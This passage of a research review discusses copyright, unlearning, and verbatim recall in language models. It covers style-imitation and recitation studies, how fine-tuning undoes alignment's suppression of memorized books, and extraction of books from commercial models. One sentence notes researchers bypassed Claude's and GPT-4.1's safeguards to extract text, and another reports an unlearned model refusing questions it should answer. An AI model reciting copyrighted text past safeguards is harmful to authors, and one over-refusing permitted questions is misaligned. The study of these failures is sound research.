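JensUn would be a poor fit for a novel in its current form. Its training target repeats the refusal until it is as long as the original answer, so a model that had unlearned a page of *Bleak House* would learn to continue it with "No idea" over and over, whereas a model retrained without that page would write a plausible Victorian scene. The model also refused some related questions that it was supposed to answer. Refusals and broken answers made up 4.2 percent of its responses on the retain set, with a rate of 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for those closest to the Cod Wars. An author's other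 novels would be even closer to the removed book, and Singh and colleagues didn't test whether a model could still write in the style of a text it had learned to refuse.

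## Fine-tuning on an author's books: style imitation and verbatim recall

The relearning experiments used models that had already gone through unlearning. In two other studies, researchers fine-tuned large commercial models that had not gone through unlearning. They trained the models on novelists' books to expand a summary of a scene into the full scene. One study measured how well the models imitated the novelists, and the other measured how much published text they reproduced.

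### Style with little copying

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, and wrote their own version of that passage.

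In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from these instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that copy would have to write.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared one human passage with one machine passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw the author's real passage and chose the version closer to it. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine's version.

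| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make these preferences look stronger than percentages do. After fine-tuning, the expert writers' odds ratio for style is 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the machine's version divided by the odds of choosing the human one, or (0.74/0.26)/(0.26/0.74). The percentages for the prompted models come from the same formula.

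The passages generated after fine-tuning contained little copied text. For five authors, the output shared no phrases with any of the author's books. The highest share of copied words was 10.2 percent, for Ishiguro, and the median was 3.6 percent. Some of these words also appeared in the summary, so the model didn't need to have memorized them. Word overlap with the real passage (ROUGE-L) was between 0.16 and 0.23, only a little higher than the 0.145 scored on MUSE by a model retrained without the Harry Potter books.

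However, the study used only 30 passages from the fine-tuned models, one per author. The researchers also replaced any output that copied from the real passage, so the low overlap is partly a result of selection. GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward wording before the judges saw the text.

Part of the improvement came from losing a chatbot's habits, such as its clichés. A program that detects machine-written text flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the steering experiments, too, a text that sounded more human could pass for a better imitation of an author. Here, though, the fine-tuned passages were compared with passages by humans, so sounding human should only have made them equally good. They probably needed something more specific to each author to win 74 percent of the comparisons.

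That could come from knowledge of the author's style, but GPT-4o had probably trained on the real passages before the study began. Even a partial memory of them could have helped it choose similar words without copying a whole phrase.

Across the 30 authors, the researchers found no relationship between the amount of fine-tuning text and the judges' preferences. For example, they had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. This suggests that a model could unlearn one of an author's novels and still imitate the author well. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o may have learned these styles before fine-tuning.

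### Recall of books outside the fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same training task to study recall. (Chakrabarty and Ginsburg worked on both studies.) The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then gave the models plot summaries of passages from books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

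They generated 100 outputs for each summary and calculated what share of a book's words appeared in at least one matching run of five or more words. Runs that repeated the summary didn't count. For example, an output containing "Fog up the river, where it winds through green fields" shares a run of six words with *Bleak House*. If another output contains "it flows among green aits", the two together cover ten of the twelve words in "Fog up the river, where it flows among green aits and meadows", even though neither has more than six correct words in a row.

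Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered an average of 7.4 percent of a book and never copied more than 26 words in a row. When the researchers fine-tuned the three models on other books by the same author, average coverage across 30 test books was 35.2 percent. When they fine-tuned the models on Murakami alone, average coverage across 51 books by 32 other authors was 48.5 percent.

The two experiments tested different books, so the second figure doesn't mean that Murakami's books work better for fine-tuning than an author's own. The second group included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage was generally higher for more popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings.

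### Short matches and long passages

In the Murakami experiment, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, 11.7 percent in runs of 10 to 19, 6.1 percent in runs of 20 to 49, and 5.6 percent in runs of 50 or more. On average, then, about 11 percent of all the words in a book were in runs of at least ten words, and fewer than 3 percent were in runs of at least 50.

The results behind these averages vary widely between books. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, including the longest run it produced in a single output.

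| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
| *The Namesake* | 7.4% | 39.8% | 20 words | 96 words |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 13 words | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

GPT-4o covered nearly the same share of *The Namesake* and *Beach Read*, but it reproduced 74 separate runs of more than 20 words from *The Namesake* and none from *Beach Read*. Much of the coverage of *Beach Read* could be ordinary phrases that many novels would use to describe the same events.

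To estimate how many matches occur by chance, Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1 percent. This is higher than the 7.4 percent that GPT-4o scored on the correct books before fine-tuning, so the 7.4 percent isn't evidence of recall. The true chance level is probably above 11.1 percent, because two accounts of the same scene share more phrases than accounts of different scenes. Novels published after the models' original training would have given a better estimate, but the researchers chose only earlier books.

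The longest passages are too long to have matched the books by chance. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The fine-tuning data didn't contain these books, so the models must have memorized the passages during their original training.

### The same passages in different models

The three models, from different companies, recalled much the same text. Coverage of each book was strongly correlated between every pair of models (0.90 or higher). The words that two models covered overlapped almost as much as the words covered in repeated tests of one model. This suggests that what a model memorizes depends heavily on the training data, which fits the evidence that repeated copies of a text lead models to recite it.

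Liu and colleagues also searched two collections of web pages, totalling about 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. On average, 61 percent of the runs had no exact match, and 26 percent had no match even when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. The researchers take the missing runs as evidence that the models trained on complete books as well as online excerpts. Because many runs matched only when capitals and punctuation were ignored, exact-match deduplication could easily miss copies of a novel.

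### Whether the training author's style matters

The particular training author's style doesn't seem to be what restores recall, because fine-tuning on different authors worked about equally well. Liu and colleagues paired five test authors with randomly chosen training authors and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on Murakami. Coverage was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average difference of 3 percent. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels also restored about as much of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's books did.

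When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose only slightly, and the models produced almost no long verbatim runs. This test used as many stories as there were Murakami passages, with the same task and an invented author's name. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores recall when the fine-tuning text overlaps with the original training data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do.

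But the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style. Training on their simple prose may move a model further from the language of any published novel. Literary prose in general could therefore help a model recall books, even if no particular author's style is necessary. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the models' original training would separate the two explanations, because those novels are literary but were not in the earlier data. The Woolf and machine-written tests also covered only one book.

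Liu and colleagues' main experiments also don't show whether training on an author's own style improves recall further. To test this, they would have to fine-tune one copy of a model on Atwood's other novels and another on the same amount of Murakami, then compare how much of *The Handmaid's Tale* each copy recalls. The reconstruction hypothesis predicts that the Atwood copy would recall at least slightly more, because knowledge of her habits should make the correct words more likely.

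### Passages recalled by theme

The fine-tuned models often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized. Such passages made up 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's recited runs of more than 20 words, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. For example, given a summary of a debate between butlers about dignity in Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, DeepSeek recited a later passage on the same subject.

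Liu and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts to measure how similar each recited passage was to the prompt. Recited passages were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be in the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt. The researchers conclude that models link memorized passages by meaning and suggest that similar style may also connect them. However, their similarity measure doesn't separate style from subject, and subject alone easily explains the butler example.

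The summaries also didn't simply reveal the original wording, since a summary's overlap with the original passage had almost no correlation with the length of the run a model produced. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that abstract cues can trigger recitation without the exact opening words. Tests of an unlearned model should therefore include plot summaries as well as prefixes.

### What alignment suppresses

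Developers normally turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot through instruction tuning. This training teaches the model to answer requests and often to refuse to recite copyrighted books. Liu and colleagues could measure recall in Llama 3.1 405B before and after instruction tuning because Meta has released both versions.

The base model reproduced as much as 92.0 percent of one book, and its longest run was 2,680 words. After instruction tuning, the model reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent of each book tested. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on Murakami's writing raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Two French novels showed the same pattern, even though all the fine-tuning text was in English.

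Instruction tuning had thus hidden much of the memorized text without removing it from the weights. Some other apparent removals may not be real either. In CopyBench, the instruct version of Llama 3 70B copied far less text than the base model, but if it behaves like the 405B model, its weights probably still contained much of the text it no longer reproduced.

But Meta's instruction tuning wasn't unlearning, so these results aren't direct evidence about NPO, Obliviate or weight edits. A researcher could test an unlearned model for benign relearning by fine-tuning it on other authors' novels and prompting it with plot summaries of the removed book. Running the same test on another memorized novel, one the model hadn't unlearned, would show how much text the fine-tuning can normally bring back.

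Filters can also hide memorized text. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, which lowered some of its scores. In 2023, before this study, OpenAI and Google told the US Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of the training data.

### Extraction without fine-tuning

Some models can reproduce almost entire books without any fine-tuning. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it could reproduce nearly word for word from the book's opening words.

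Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar with four commercial models. They first checked whether a model would continue the opening of a book and, if it did, asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The extraction didn't always succeed.

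Memorization varied greatly between books in these two studies and in Liu and colleagues' study. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may reproduce more text or less.

### Reconciling imitation with recitation

The reader study by Chakrabarty and colleagues found little copying after fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues found a great deal after nearly the same training. The results differ mainly because the two studies measured different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated how much of a single output came from an author's books, after replacing outputs that copied the real passage. Liu and colleagues calculated how much of a book appeared anywhere in 100 outputs per passage.

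A set of outputs can together cover much of a passage even if each one copies only a little. If 3.6 percent of the words in each 400-word output are copied, 100 outputs contain 1,440 copied words, more than three times the length of the original passage. Many would be repeats, and some would come from elsewhere in the author's work, but the rest could still cover much of the passage.

A user can therefore generate new prose in an author's style and discard any passages copied from the author's books. This separates style from recitation in the output, but the memorized text remains in the model. Liu and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a model to imitate an author may reproduce that author's text without realizing it.

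The two studies also allow a rough comparison of style and recall, because 14 of the 15 authors whose own books Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning were among the 30 in the reader study. GPT-4o reproduced far more text from some of these authors than from others, with 117 runs of more than 20 words from Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, one from Ottessa Moshfegh's *Eileen* and none from Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*. Yet in the reader study, judges preferred the fine-tuned model's style to that of the human writers for 29 of the 30 authors. GPT-4o can apparently imitate an author convincingly even when it reproduces very little of that author's work.

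The comparison is loose because the two studies fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, and the absence of long verbatim runs doesn't rule out partial memory. Chakrabarty and colleagues have released the judges' individual choices, so researchers could check whether GPT-4o is better at imitating the writers whose text it reproduces most. A strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since a model probably has more chances to learn both the style and the text of a famous writer's books. Finding no strong correlation would be better evidence that style doesn't depend on verbatim recall.
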